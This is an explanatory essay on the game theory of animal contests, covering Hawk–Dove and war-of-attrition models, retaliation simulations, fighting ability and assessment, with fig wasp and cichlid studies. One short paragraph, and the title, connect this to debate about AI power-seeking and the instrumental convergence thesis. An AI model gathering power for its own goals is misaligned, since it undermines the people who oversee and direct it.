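# Animal contests and conditional aggression: when fighting pays, and what that suggests about power-seeking in AI

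## Why most animal fights are restrained

Animals of the same species compete for food, mates, nest sites and rank. A contest is a dispute between two of them over something they cannot both have. Some contests end in wounds or death, but many end with a display or a shoving match, after which one animal leaves and the other keeps the prize. Since the 1970s biologists have studied contests mainly with evolutionary game theory, the mathematics of situations in which an animal's best action depends on what others do. They use it to work out when fighting leads to more offspring than yielding, waiting or sharing.

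In many species of snake, males wrestle each other without using their fangs. Mule deer bucks crash their antlers together furiously, but a buck holds off when its opponent turns away and exposes its flank. Arabian oryx have horns so long and swept back that two rival males must kneel, heads between their knees, to point them at each other. Maynard Smith and Price (1973) called this pattern "limited war" in *The Logic of Animal Conflict*, the short paper that gave the study of animal contests its modern form. They found the pattern puzzling because the winner of a fight between males typically gains mates, territory or rank, and so passes on more genes than the loser. One would therefore expect natural selection to produce the deadliest weapons and the most ruthless use of them.

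Ethologists, who study animal behaviour in nature, had been collecting examples of restrained fighting for years. Eibl-Eibesfeldt (1961), in *The Fighting Behavior of Animals*, described rattlesnakes that could kill each other with one bite. Rival males instead glide side by side with the front third of the body raised, pushing head against head, until one briefly pins the other to the ground and then lets it go. He also described a film of two fallow deer in which one stag happened to turn and expose its hindquarters. The other stag waited until they were face to face again before attacking.

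The oryx may be one of the weaker examples. Maynard Smith and Price took it from Darwin, but Eibl-Eibesfeldt cited Fritz Walther, who had observed a related oryx and concluded that the horns lock the two heads together for a pushing match. On that reading, the horns are less odd. How common restraint is also remains debatable. A reviewer of Maynard Smith's work in the London Review of Books thought that Konrad Lorenz, the ethologist who did most to make restrained fighting famous, had probably exaggerated its importance, and noted that Darwin's survey of male combat is mostly a list of carnage. The reviewer did not doubt that some species fight with restraint, and their behavior still needs explaining.

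### The good of the species

Until the 1960s, the usual explanation was that restraint benefits the species. Eibl-Eibesfeldt thought that fighting was useful because it spaced animals out and selected the stronger ones for breeding. He thought killing would undermine this, because the loser may be a healthy animal that is too young to win. Lorenz and the biologist Julian Huxley reasoned similarly.

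For this to work, groups of restrained animals would have to outlast groups of ruthless ones often enough for selection between groups to shape behaviour. Suppose that all the members of a group fight by harmless rules and a mutant appears that bites. It wins its disputes and leaves more offspring than its neighbours, and its offspring inherit the habit. Biting may eventually harm the group, but individuals breed and die much faster than groups do, so the habit will probably have spread long before the group dies out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives Richard Dawkins's name for this process, "subversion from within", and illustrates it with figures. When two altruists meet, each gains 11 units of reproduction. Two selfish animals gain 5 each. When an altruist meets a selfish animal, the selfish one gains 20 and the altruist nothing. If animals meet at random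 and a fraction *a* of them are altruists, an altruist gains 11*a* on average, while a selfish animal gains 20*a* + 5(1 − *a*), or 5 + 15*a*, which is larger for every value of *a*. Altruists therefore die out, and the average gain falls from 11 to 5.

Selection between groups can sometimes outweigh this. According to *Multilevel selection with kin and non-kin groups, experimental results with Japanese quail*, it is most effective when groups are small, consist of close relatives, rarely exchange migrants, and die out completely when they fail. Most biologists think these conditions rarely occur together. Maynard Smith reached a similar view in 1964 using a highly simplified model, which Prosocial World's *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 8 anatomy of a model* retells. In the model, a species of mouse lives entirely in haystacks, and a single fertilised female founds the colony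 in each. He assumed that if even one of the founding genes in a haystack caused aggression, docile genes would have vanished from it by the time the mice dispersed. The sequel, *Truth and reconciliation for group selection 9 anatomy of a model continued*, objects that this assumption puts docility at the greatest possible disadvantage.

The objection is fair, and since the 1990s some biologists have revived a more careful form of group selection. In most if not all cases, this form is mathematically equivalent to kin selection, in which a gene spreads because it helps relatives that carry copies of it. Kin selection may well explain some restraint, since a reckless fighter may injure its relatives. Neither theory supports the older assumption that selection produces whatever is good for the species.

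Maynard Smith and Price looked instead for an advantage to the individual. An animal that always attacks will sooner or later meet one that hits back, and then it risks serious injury. An animal that retreats unhurt loses this prize but can compete for another. Their paper used a computer simulation to show that, for such reasons, limited war can be better for the individual as well as for the species. Price had worked out much of the argument by 1968, in a long manuscript about antlers that he sent to the journal *Nature*. Grodwohl and Parker (2023) recount in *The early rise and spread of evolutionary game theory* that Maynard Smith refereed the manuscript and recommended cuts, but Price put it aside. The joint paper followed five years after the submission.

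More recently, Leimar and McNamara (2023), in *Game theory in biology*, conclude that restraint depends less on the threat of retaliation than on the loser's remaining chances of breeding. An animal with little or no prospect of breeding after a defeat has no reason to withdraw, so fights turn deadly. Newly emerged honeybee queens fight to the death, although they are probably related, because at most one of them can inherit the colony. Male fig wasps that emerge in the same fig also fight dangerously, and a comparison across species found worse injuries where fewer females emerge per fig. Maynard Smith and Price had already expected total war in a species whose males fight a single battle on which all their reproduction depends.

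### Fitness, payoff and strategy

These arguments compare different things, such as a wound, a lost afternoon and a mate, so they need a common scale. Biologists use fitness, an individual's expected number of offspring, and define the payoff of a contest as the resulting change in fitness. Maynard Smith (1974) pointed out in *The Theory of Games and the Evolution of Animal Conflicts* that game theory is in this respect easier to apply to animals than to people. An economist has to decide how much money is worth a given risk of death, whereas a biologist can in principle ask how much each outcome adds to or takes from reproduction, although this is hard to measure in the field.

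The value of winning a contest is the difference between what the winner gets and what the loser can still get elsewhere. If two birds dispute a territory, the loser will usually breed somewhere else, probably in a poorer spot. If the disputed territory would yield five chicks and the alternative three, winning is worth two chicks. Similarly, winning a piece of food saves an animal the effort of finding another, which may be much less than the energy in the food itself. The disadvantages of fighting include injury, energy used on display and any delay in starting to breed.

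A strategy is a rule for what to do in each situation an animal may meet, such as "display, and attack only if attacked". Maynard Smith calls it a "behavioural phenotype", a trait like body size or colour, in *The basic model*, a chapter of his 1982 book *Evolution and the Theory of Games*. The animal need not know that it has one. Individuals inherit slightly different tendencies, and the tendencies that lead to more offspring become common over generations. Behaviour can then look calculated although no animal did any calculating. Maynard Smith (1989) summed this up in *Do Animals Respect Ownership?* as "natural selection replaces reason". A gene need only make the behaviour more likely, not dictate it.

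An animal's abilities limit its strategies as much as its motivation does. Maynard Smith recalled having to tell ethologists, who tended to explain everything by motivation, that when a cheetah catches an antelope it would be silly to conclude that the antelope did not want to escape. Any claim that a strategy is best holds only against the alternatives the species could produce.

### Evolutionarily stable strategies

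A biter does well among animals that never bite back but may do badly among other biters. Biologists call this frequency dependence, and it means that strategies have no fixed ranking. Maynard Smith and Price therefore looked for what they called an evolutionarily stable strategy, or ESS. If nearly all of a population uses an ESS, no rare alternative can do better and spread.

To make this exact, write E(X, Y) for the expected payoff to an animal that uses strategy X against an opponent that uses Y. Let I be the common strategy and J a rare alternative. Then I is an ESS if, for every possible J, one of these two conditions holds:

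1. E(I, I) > E(J, I)
2. E(I, I) = E(J, I), and E(I, J) > E(J, J)

The two conditions follow from the average payoffs. Suppose that a small fraction *p* of the animals use J and that opponents meet at random. A user of I then earns (1 − *p*)E(I, I) + *p*E(I, J) on average, and a user of J earns (1 − *p*)E(J, I) + *p*E(J, J). While *p* is tiny, nearly every opponent uses I, so the terms with (1 − *p*) determine which strategy earns more, which gives the first condition. If those terms are equal, the rare meetings with J determine it, which gives the second.

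A small game in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) shows why the tie-break is needed. When two animals using strategy A meet, each earns 2. In every other meeting, whether A against B or B against B, each animal earns 1. In a population of B-users, a single A-mutant earns 1, the same as everyone else, so selection does not remove it, and its descendants may increase by chance. Once a fraction *p* of the population uses A, A-users sometimes meet each other and earn 1 + *p* on average, while B-users still earn 1. A then spreads until B disappears. B fails the tie-break because E(B, A) is only 1, while E(A, A) is 2.

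If the only change is that two A's injure each other when they meet, so that each earns 0, a lone A-mutant still does as well as everyone else. But as A becomes more common, its average payoff falls to 1 − *p*, and selection makes it rarer again. B is now an ESS. The Nash equilibrium, the standard solution in economists' game theory, does not distinguish the two cases, because it requires only that no player could gain by changing its own choice alone. A population of B-users meets that requirement in both.

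Animals in a stable population do not necessarily do well. With the earlier figures for altruists and selfish animals, selfishness is an ESS because a selfish animal gets 5 against its own kind, while an altruist would get nothing against selfish animals. Yet animals in a population of altruists would each get more than twice as much. A game may also have several ESSs, and then the population's starting point determines where it ends up. Or it may have none. Maynard Smith reported a simulated population with three available strategies that cycled and never settled.

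### Pure and mixed strategies

A pure strategy always produces the same action in the same situation. A mixed strategy chooses at random between two or more actions with fixed probabilities, for instance attacking in one contest out of three and otherwise retreating. It can be stable only if every action in the mix does equally well against it. If attacking did better than retreating, animals that attacked a little more often would leave more offspring, and the proportions would shift. A stable mixed strategy therefore ties with each of its component actions, so it can't meet the first condition against them and must meet the tie-break condition instead.

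A population can reach the same overall mix of attacking and retreating in two ways. For example, every animal may attack in a third of its contests, or a third of the animals may always attack while the rest always retreat. In a large population, an animal that meets a random opponent faces the same odds either way, and in 1974 Maynard Smith accepted both as forms of the same stable state. Bergstrom and Godfrey-Smith have since argued in *Pure versus mixed strategists* that natural selection distinguishes between them, though some theories treat them as equivalent. Maynard Smith regarded mixed behaviour as one of the theory's clearest predictions, and learned only after the 1973 paper that Geoff Parker had already found it in dung flies.

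Behaviour can also vary under a pure strategy, if the strategy prescribes different actions in different situations. Maynard Smith's chapter *Mixed strategies*, also from the 1982 book, distinguishes this from a mixed strategy. Biologists call it a conditional strategy, and "fight if larger, yield if smaller" is an example. The different actions do equally well under a mixed strategy but need not under a conditional one. A small animal that yields may do worse than its larger opponent, but better than if it had fought. Seeing some animals attack and others retreat is not enough to tell which kind of strategy they follow. In Maynard Smith's example of winter flocks of Harris sparrows, darker birds are more aggressive and outrank paler ones. To interpret that as a mixed ESS, one would have to show that pale birds do as well as dark ones.

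People debating whether AI systems would seek power have also drawn on this theory. Some expect almost any system that pursues a goal to gather power, because power helps with so many goals (the instrumental convergence thesis). Others reply that such a system, like an animal in a contest, would do so only when it stood to gain more than it would lose.

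## The Hawk–Dove game and the war of attrition

The simplest model of a contest allows only two strategies. A Hawk attacks until its opponent retreats or one of them is injured. A Dove displays, and retreats if its opponent attacks. Both strategies occur within one species. Leimar and McNamara point out that the 1973 paper by Maynard Smith and Price, which many biologists credit with the game, used a more complicated model with five strategies. The two-strategy version came a little later, and *The Logic of Asymmetric Contests* (Maynard Smith and Parker, 1976) set it out in the form that follows.

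Two equally strong animals compete for a prize worth V, and losing a fight costs C. Each entry is the average payoff to the animal named on the left.

| | Against a Hawk | Against a Dove |
|---|---|---|
| **Hawk** | (V − C)/2 | V |
| **Dove** | 0 | V/2 |

When two Hawks meet, each has an even chance of gaining V and an even chance of losing C. When a Hawk meets a Dove, the Hawk takes the prize without a fight and the Dove gets nothing. Two Doves compete by display, and each wins half the time. In the model, displaying does not reduce either Dove's payoff.

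A population of Doves is never stable, because a rare Hawk earns V where the Doves earn V/2. In a population of Hawks, everyone earns (V − C)/2 and a rare Dove earns 0. If V is greater than C, the Hawks' payoff is positive, so Doves cannot invade and the ESS is always to escalate. If V is less than C, Hawks lose more than they gain by fighting each other, so Doves spread. Neither pure strategy is then stable, and the ESS is a mixture of the two.

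Let P be the probability of escalating in that mixture. Escalating and displaying must do equally well against it, so

P(V − C)/2 + (1 − P)V = (1 − P)V/2

The left side is the payoff to an animal that escalates, and the right side is the payoff to one that displays. Moving everything to the left and multiplying by 2 gives V − PC = 0, so P = V/C.

The tie-break condition must also hold. Against a mutant that escalates with a different probability P′, the mixed strategy earns C(P − P′)²/2 more than the mutant earns against its own kind. This difference is always positive, so the mixture is an ESS.

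With V = 2 and C = 10, either one fifth of the animals play Hawk or every animal plays Hawk in one fifth of its contests. A Hawk averages −4 in the fifth of its contests that are against other Hawks and gains 2 in the rest, for an overall average of 0.8. A Dove gains nothing against Hawks and averages 1 against other Doves, so its overall average is also 0.8. If every animal played Dove, the average would be 1.0. The 0.2 difference comes from fights, which break out when two Hawks meet, in 4% of contests.

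Fighting grows quickly as C falls while V stays at 2:

| C | Share playing Hawk | Meetings that become fights | Average payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 10% | 1% | 0.9 |
| 10 | 20% | 4% | 0.8 |
| 5 | 40% | 16% | 0.6 |
| 2.5 | 80% | 64% | 0.2 |
| 2 | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 0.5 |

Halving the cost of losing a fight, C, from 10 to 5 makes fights four times as common, so the total harm from fighting doubles. Milder weapons therefore leave the animals worse off until C drops below V. At that point every meeting is a fight, so any further fall in C benefits them.

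### Retaliation

A Dove never fights back, but a snake or a deer can. Maynard Smith and Price had allowed for this in 1973. Leimar and McNamara think the idea probably came from Cold War theories of deterrence, which Price knew well. In the computer simulation, two equally strong animals took turns. At each turn an animal could use a conventional tactic, such as wrestling, or a dangerous one, such as biting, or it could retreat and lose. Each dangerous move had a 0.10 chance of seriously injuring the opponent, which then had to retreat. Winning brought 60 points, a serious injury cost 100 and a scratch cost 2. An animal that escaped serious injury also gained up to 20 points for the time and energy it saved if the contest was short. Maynard Smith and Price compared five strategies:

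- Mouse never uses dangerous tactics, and retreats unhurt as soon as its opponent does.
- Hawk always uses dangerous tactics.
- Bully attacks an opponent that is behaving conventionally, backs down to conventional tactics when attacked, and retreats at the second attack.
- Retaliator behaves conventionally, but answers every dangerous move with one of its own.
- Prober-Retaliator is a Retaliator that occasionally (with probability 0.05) tries a dangerous move, and keeps going if its opponent does not hit back.

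The program ran 2,000 contests for each of the fifteen possible pairings. The table gives the average payoff to the strategy at the top of each column against the opponent on the left.

| Opponent | Mouse earns | Hawk earns | Bully earns | Retaliator earns | Prober-Retaliator earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Mouse** | 29.0 | 80.0 | 80.0 | 29.0 | 56.7 |
| **Hawk** | 19.5 | −19.5 | 4.9 | −22.3 | −20.1 |
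| **Bully** | 19.5 | 74.6 | 41.5 | 57.1 | 59.4 |
| **Retaliator** | 29.0 | −18.1 | 11.9 | 29.0 | 26.9 |
| **Prober-Retaliator** | 17.2 | −18.9 | 11.2 | 23.1 | 21.9 |

Each row shows how rare newcomers would do in a population that uses the strategy on the left. Among Hawks, a Mouse earns 19.5 and a Hawk −19.5, so Hawk is not stable. Among Retaliators, a Hawk earns −18.1 and a Retaliator 29.0, and no strategy does better. Maynard Smith and Price therefore called Retaliator an ESS.

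This claim is slightly too strong. A Mouse also earns 29.0 among Retaliators, and the tie-break does not separate them, because Mice and Retaliators never attack each other. Mice can therefore become more common by chance. Once they exceed about 7% of the population, Prober-Retaliators do better than Retaliators, since probing is an advantage only against Mice. Maynard Smith and Price expected a mixture of mostly the two retaliating types, with a few Mice always present because young, old and sick animals would behave like Mice whatever their genes. Both retaliating types normally fight by the harmless rules, so the main conclusion about limited war still holds.

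It also suggests why many species have a sharp line between fair and foul tactics. Natural selection can probably more easily produce a snake that never bites a rival than one that bites only up to a certain strength. But some animals must sometimes back up their displays with force, or mutants that ignored displays would spread.

The same five strategies have a second stable outcome, a mixture of Hawks and Bullies. Maynard Smith and Parker report that Gale and Eaves found it in 1975. On the averages in the table, Hawks and Bullies do equally well when about 58% of the animals are Hawks. Each then earns about 20.4, against 19.5 for a Mouse, 13.6 for a Prober-Retaliator and 11.4 for a Retaliator, so none of the others can invade. In this mixture, a third of all meetings are between two Hawks. Two species with the same weapons and prizes could therefore end up with very different habits, depending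 on how their ancestors behaved. Maynard Smith and Parker compare this to ostriches, antelopes and kangaroos, which all move fast over open plains but in different ways.

### When all-out fighting pays

Maynard Smith and Price thought that moderate changes to their figures would not alter the result, but they gave two large changes that would make Hawk the best strategy. One is to raise the chance that a dangerous move causes injury from 0.10 to 0.90. Retaliation then offers little protection, because the animal that strikes first usually disables its opponent before the opponent can strike back. They called this a "Pre-emptive Strike" policy.

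Striking first is the stable policy only where a victim cannot get away in time. In the original program, a Mouse could escape unhurt from a first attack. An animal that could still do this would earn about 20 against a Hawk, while two Hawks would average about −10. Maynard Smith and Price suspected that few species met this condition, since an animal with excessively dangerous weapons would often harm its own relatives.

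The other change is to give retreat a penalty of 100, the same as for a serious injury. A Mouse that meets a Hawk would then average −80.5 instead of 19.5, while a Hawk that meets another Hawk would still average −19.5. This fits males that fight only one battle in their lives. For a long-lived species with many chances to mate, Maynard Smith and Price suggested the opposite change, raising the injury penalty to 500, which would favor caution even more.

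In 1990 Enquist and Leimar developed the point about retreat into a general theory of fatal fighting. Leaving aside effects on relatives, the most an animal can lose through injury is the offspring it could still have expected to produce. If the present prize is worth more than those offspring, V exceeds C and selection favours fighting, however deadly the weapons. *Lethal Fighting in Nematodes Is Dependent on Developmental Pathway* adds that a compact, valuable prize and competitors that cannot leave it also favour such fights. Its example is a group of parasitic worms that develop and breed inside an insect they have killed, where the males coil around each other and often inflict fatal injuries. Most known cases of fatal fighting are in insects and spiders. *Effect of variation in objective resource value on extreme male combat*, on a parasitic wasp, links this to their mating habits.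 In many arthropods a female mates only once or a few times and lives only briefly as an adult, so a male that loses one mating may have few other chances.

In many fig wasp species, the males are wingless and compete inside a single fig for the females that emerge there. Moore, Obbard and colleagues (2008), in *Fighting strategies in two species of fig wasp*, cut open figs from trees around Brisbane and watched the males under a microscope. In a *Sycoscapter* species, which averaged about four females per fig, 8 of the 18 losers (44%) had life-threatening injuries, and no winner was hurt. In a *Philotrypesis* species, which averaged about seven, 4 of the 36 losers (11%) had such injuries. Fights were more dangerous in the species with fewer other females to compete for, as Enquist and Leimar would expect.

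The samples are small, though, and the number of females cannot be the whole explanation. A second *Philotrypesis* species has almost as few females per fig as the *Sycoscapter* species (4.1 against 3.9), yet its males retreat without fighting when they are unlikely to win. It is also unclear what most of the *Sycoscapter* males were fighting for, since only 5 of their 18 fights were over a particular female. Moore and colleagues suggest that the rest were over control of the hollow centre of the fig, from which a male can quickly reach females elsewhere. If so, V is the value of several matings, which makes severe fights easier to understand.

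### The war of attrition

The Hawk–Dove game assumes that two Doves can settle a dispute without loss to either. But if neither animal can hurt the other, the one that displays longer wins, and it is not obvious why either should stop. Maynard Smith analysed this situation, which he and Parker later called the war of attrition.

Each animal has a limit on the time and energy it will spend before giving up. Both animals spend at the same rate, so each spends the lower of the two limits. If the limits are *m*₁ and *m*₂, with *m*₁ higher, the winner receives V − *m*₂ and the loser −*m*₂. No fixed limit is stable. If every animal had the same limit, a mutant that held out slightly longer would win every contest. If the common limit were above V/2, the animals' average payoff would be negative, and a mutant that gave up immediately would do better.

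The stable strategy is to vary. Let *p*(*x*) be the probability density of limits in the population, and S(*x*) the share of animals whose limit is higher than *x*. An animal with limit *m* beats any opponent with a lower limit *x*, and gains V − *x*. Against the rest it loses and pays *m*. Its average payoff is therefore

E(*m*) = ∫₀ᵐ (V − *x*) *p*(*x*) d*x* − *m* S(*m*)

In a stable mixture every limit must do equally well, so E(*m*) cannot change as *m* changes. Setting its derivative to zero gives V*p*(*m*) = S(*m*), and the solution is

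*p*(*x*) = (1/V) e^(−*x*/V)

The times animals are prepared to wait follow an exponential distribution with an average of V, so most give up fairly early and a few hold out for a very long time. Like the Hawk–Dove mixture, this strategy passes the tie-break, because against a mutant with any fixed limit it earns at least 0.19V more than the mutant earns against its own kind.

Displaying a little longer costs an animal a small extra amount, *d*. If opponents' limits are exponentially distributed, the chance that its opponent gives up during that time is *d*/V, however long the contest has already lasted. Victory is worth V, so the expected gain is also *d*. The animal therefore does equally well by stopping or continuing, whatever it has already spent. As Maynard Smith and Parker noted, identical animals could produce this distribution if each had a constant chance of giving up at every moment.

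The average payoff is zero. An animal that gives up at once gains and loses nothing, and every other limit does equally well. On average, each animal wins V/2 and loses V/2 through display. In about one contest in seven, both animals hold out beyond V, and even the winner loses more through display than the prize is worth. V is only the difference between winning and losing, so an average payoff of zero does not mean that the animals starve. Still, if two animals could toss a coin and abide by the result, each would average V/2.

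The Hawk–Dove figures therefore overstate how well Doves do. If two Doves waste the whole value of the prize on display, the V/2 in the bottom right of the matrix becomes 0, and the same derivation gives a Hawk share of 2V/(V + C). With V = 2 and C = 10, this is a third instead of a fifth. Fights break out in 11% of meetings, and the average payoff falls from 0.8 to 0.

Maynard Smith drew two predictions from the model. Contests between similar animals should vary greatly in length, and an animal's display should not reveal how long the animal will continue. An animal that showed it was about to stop would encourage its opponent to wait a little longer. Boasting would not help, since every animal would then claim that it would never give up. The best evidence he knew of was Simpson's 1968 study of Siamese fighting fish. Contests varied widely in length, and eventual winners and losers behaved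 alike until near the end. The model could not explain why the fish used so many different displays.

Fights between male *Sycoscapter* wasps are much rougher, but they also provide some support for the war of attrition. The fights lasted from 2 to 75 seconds and were longer when the loser was larger, but the winner's size made no difference. This pattern would be expected if each male fights until it reaches its own limit and larger males have higher limits. Losers of long fights also had worse injuries, but Moore and colleagues think they gave up because of the time and energy they had spent, not their wounds.

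Real contests often fall between a harmless display and an all-out fight. Maynard Smith and Parker also modelled a contest in which each animal chooses how far it is prepared to escalate, and the risk of injury rises with each step. If C is less than V, both go to the limit. Otherwise the ESS is again a mixture, and animals accept less risk as C grows. Their solution implies that a share V/C of contests ends in injury. With V = 2 and C = 10 that is 20%, compared with 4% in the Hawk–Dove game, so being able to escalate gradually does not make these animals safer. The average payoff is zero here too, because an animal that accepts no risk gets nothing.

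### What the models leave out

All these models assume that the two animals are equally strong, although real opponents often differ greatly in strength. The models also leave out roles such as owner and intruder, and any memory of earlier contests. Maynard Smith thought that age and past experience with the same opponent were probably the most important omissions from the war of attrition.

Křivan and Cressman (2022), in *The asymmetric Hawk-Dove game with costs measured as time lost*, removed the risk of injury, which in the ordinary game would make every animal a Hawk. They assumed instead that fights take time and that fighters need time to recover, the loser perhaps longer than the winner. If the lost time is long enough, a mixture of Hawks and Doves can be stable. For some recovery times, an all-Hawk population and an all-Dove population are each stable, which never happens in the ordinary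 game.

Křivan and Cressman also doubt that biologists can put V and C on one scale. A stag's gain is a number of females and its cost may be a broken leg, and they write that expressing the two in a common currency "seems to be impossible". Fitness is such a currency in principle, but it is hard to measure, and errors matter because the ESS depends on the ratio of V to C. An observer who overestimated the cost of injury by a factor of two would predict only a quarter as many fights as actually occur.

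Leimar and McNamara are more concerned about the assumption that all animals are alike. They argue that much of what animals do in a contest makes sense only if opponents differ. For example, a stag would have little reason to assess a rival's strength if all stags were equally strong.

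## Fighting ability, assessment and display

Real stags differ in weight, age, condition and skill, and these differences affect both whether a fight starts and who would win it. In 1974 Geoff Parker introduced the term resource-holding potential, or RHP, for an animal's absolute fighting ability. Green, Briffa and Cant, in *Assessment during Intergroup Contests*, liken it to the weight, height and reach that commentators read out before a boxing match. Biologists can rarely measure RHP itself, so they use the trait that best predicts who wins. This is usually body mass, but it may be weapon size or, where rivals wear each other out, fat reserves. Mesterton-Gibbons and Heap (2014), in *Variation between Self- and Mutual Assessment in Animal Contests*, count the ability to withstand the strain of a contest as part of RHP. A light animal with great stamina may therefore have a high RHP in a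 species that competes by display.

RHP is separate from motivation. Suppose a small, hungry bird drives a larger, well-fed one away from some seeds. The larger bird would win an all-out fight, but the seeds are worth less to it, so it gives up sooner. Aggressiveness is a third factor, because some individuals are readier than others to start or press a fight, whatever their strength or the prize. Someone who sees only which animal won can't tell which of these factors decided the contest, so a fair test of the effect of size has to keep the value of the prize the same for both animals.

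### Three kinds of difference

Maynard Smith and Parker distinguished three kinds of asymmetry in a contest. One animal may have more to gain by winning, perhaps because it has already built a nest on the disputed territory. One may have greater fighting ability (RHP). Or the two may differ in a way that affects neither the value of winning nor the chance of it, such as which of them arrived first. Maynard Smith and Parker called this an uncorrelated asymmetry and doubted that a pure example exists, but they analysed it to find out whether such a difference could still prevent a fight.

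Arrival order can settle contests even when it doesn't affect who would win a fight. With V = 2 and C = 10, animals that ignore who came first average 0.8. A rare mutant that attacks if it came first and retreats if it came second also earns 0.8 against them. But two mutants never fight each other, and each takes the prize half the time, so they average 1.0, while an ordinary animal averages only 0.2 against a mutant. The rule therefore spreads. Once it is common, a latecomer that attacks gets into a fight and averages −4, whereas retreating would give it 0.

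The opposite rule, under which latecomers win, would be just as stable. Maynard Smith later wrote that it is almost "as if animals could toss a coin". Researchers disagree about whether ownership works this way in nature or owners win because they have more to lose.

Differences in RHP give a similar result for a more obvious reason. Let the larger animal win a fraction *x* of fights. If the smaller one faces a rival that is sure to attack, fighting earns it V(1 − *x*) − C*x* on average, and leaving earns it nothing. It should leave if

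C/V > (1 − *x*)/*x*

If its larger rival wins 60% of fights, the smaller animal should yield when the harm from an injury is more than about 0.67 times the value of the prize. With a prize worth V = 2 and an injury harm of C = 10, it would lose 5.2 on average by fighting. The larger animal does best to attack because it knows its rival will leave.

A rule under which the larger animal always gives way to the smaller is also stable if C/V is greater than *x*/(1 − *x*). For V = 2 and C = 10, this means that the larger animal wins fewer than five sixths of fights. It gives way because, although it would usually win, it would risk serious injury against an opponent that never backs down. Maynard Smith and Parker called such strategies paradoxical and thought them unlikely in nature. They showed why for a war of attrition in which the prize is worth more to one animal than to the other. In a population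 that ignores this difference, a mutant that waits only when it has more to gain gets a better than average prize for the usual amount of waiting, so it spreads. A mutant that waits only when it has less to gain gets a poorer prize for the same amount of waiting and dies out.

This assumes that both animals know which of them is larger. Maynard Smith and Parker also modelled contests in which half the animals are large and half small, the larger always wins, and each animal misjudges its opponent's relative size a third of the time. The rule "attack if the opponent seems smaller, display if it seems larger" was stable for any C between about 0.2 and 18 times V. If C is five times V, animals that seem equal should only display, so a fight breaks out only when two equal animals each misjudge the other as smaller. That happens in about one contest in 72, compared with one in 25 in the ordinary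 Hawk–Dove game. Valerius Geist's observations of Dall sheep fit this pattern. When an unfamiliar ram joined a group, horn size partly settled his rank without a clash, and he fought only rams of about his own size.

### Learning during a contest

Rams can see each other's horns, but an animal often can't tell how strong a rival is until the contest has begun. Maynard Smith and Parker imagined a butting match in rounds, in which the stronger ram wins each round with probability *x*. Victory is worth 10 points. Losing the first round takes away 1 point, and the loss doubles with each later round, to 16 for the fifth. The rams know how unequal opponents usually are, but not which of them is stronger. If *x* is 0.95 or more, the stable strategy is to leave after losing the first round, because the result almost certainly shows who is stronger. If *x* is 0.85 or 0.9, it is to stay until losing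 the second round, and if *x* is between 0.7 and 0.8, until losing the third. Between equal rams, the results carry no information, and the stable strategy is a mixture in which 28% leave after losing the first round and 72% stay until they lose the fourth.

For simplicity, these rams took only the latest round into account. In 1983 Magnus Enquist and Olof Leimar published the sequential assessment model, in which animals use everything they have learned so far. Each push or display gives both animals a noisy estimate of the difference in their RHP, since a strong fish may slip or push at a bad angle. If a single estimate is typically wrong by σ, the average of *n* independent estimates is typically wrong by σ/√*n*. An animal therefore needs four times as many exchanges to be equally sure about a difference half as large. It gives up when the average makes it likely enough that it is the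 weaker animal. Early on, when the average is unreliable, only a very bad result should make it leave.

The model's main prediction is that contests last longer, and use more energy or risk more injury, when rivals are better matched. The animals should also go through the same sequence of behaviours each time, from mild to dangerous, without returning to milder ones, and keep a steady intensity within each phase. If a contest goes on to the next phase, the length of the completed phase should not depend on how unequal the animals are, because contests between clearly unequal animals have already ended. Parker and Rubenstein (1981) reached a related conclusion in *Role assessment, reserve strategy, and acquisition of information in asymmetric animal conflicts*. They found that selection favours short contests when each round takes a lot of energy or risks serious injury relative to the value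 of the prize, when the animals learn a lot about fighting ability from each round, and when the difference in ability is large.

The best-known tests of the model used cichlid fish. Enquist and Jakobsson (1986), in *Decision Making and Assessment in the Fighting Behaviour of Nannacara anomala*, staged fights between fish of clearly different weights from a small South American species. The smaller the difference, the longer the fights lasted, and the more likely the fish were to go from beating their tails at each other to wrestling with locked mouths. Koops and Grant (1993), in *Weight asymmetry and sequential assessment in convict cichlid contests*, staged fights between convict cichlids in which the larger fish weighed from 1.02 to 4.86 times as much as the smaller. The fish displayed side-on, then bit, then wrestled with their mouths, then circled. Contests were shorter when the weights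 were more unequal, but, as the model predicts, the length of a completed phase did not depend on the weights. Contrary to the model, behaviours from different phases overlapped in time, and contest lengths varied in ways it could not explain.

### Does the loser judge its rival?

In the sequential model, the loser leaves because it has compared itself with its opponent. Biologists call this mutual assessment. Under self-assessment, an animal has no information about its opponent and continues until the time and energy it has used reach a limit, which is higher for stronger animals. The animal that reaches its limit first loses. Mutual assessment seems better because a weak animal can leave before wasting much effort, and for years biologists generally assumed that animals used it.

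A study of male damselflies, which compete in flight for mating territories, cast doubt on this. *Animal Contests as Evolutionary Games* (American Scientist, 1998) reports that Jim Marden and Jonathan Waage staged contests between males with different fat reserves. The leaner male gave up in more than 90% of them, but contests between closely matched males lasted no longer than the others. A damselfly's fat is inside its body, and Marden found no link between fat and anything a rival could see, such as body length or wingspan.

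Mike Mesterton-Gibbons, Marden and Lee Dugatkin therefore modelled a war of attrition in which each male knows only his own reserves. A strategy is the share of those reserves he is prepared to spend, and winning is worth more to a male with more fat left. If reserves vary enough between males, there is an ESS in which every male is prepared to spend the same share, which is at least half. The fatter male then always wins, although neither has assessed the other. So a win by the stronger animal doesn't prove that the loser recognised its opponent's strength.

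Marden later added more contests, and the fatter male won 86% of the total. Among contests of more than 500 seconds, the difference in fat explained 14% of the variation in contest length, and the loser's remaining fat explained 29%. This is only weak evidence for self-assessment, because most of the variation had some other cause. The American Scientist article calls the results inconclusive.

Taylor and Elwood (2003), in *The mismeasure of animal contests*, found a more general problem. Self-assessment can make contests shorter between unequal rivals, a pattern that many researchers had reported and taken as evidence of mutual assessment. Suppose that sizes are spread evenly from 0 to 10 and that every animal persists for as many minutes as its size. Each contest then lasts as many minutes as the loser's size. A loser of size 2 has on average met a rival 4 units larger, and a loser of size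 8 a rival only 1 unit larger. Long contests are therefore mostly between similar animals, and the correlation between size difference and duration is −0.5, although no animal has assessed its opponent's size.

Taylor and Elwood's solution was to relate contest length to the RHP of losers and winners separately. Stronger losers last longer under both mutual assessment and self-assessment. Under mutual assessment, a stronger winner should also shorten the contest, because the loser notices sooner that it is outclassed. Under self-assessment, the winner's strength should have little relationship with contest length, or a weak positive one, because large losers last longer and must have met still larger winners.

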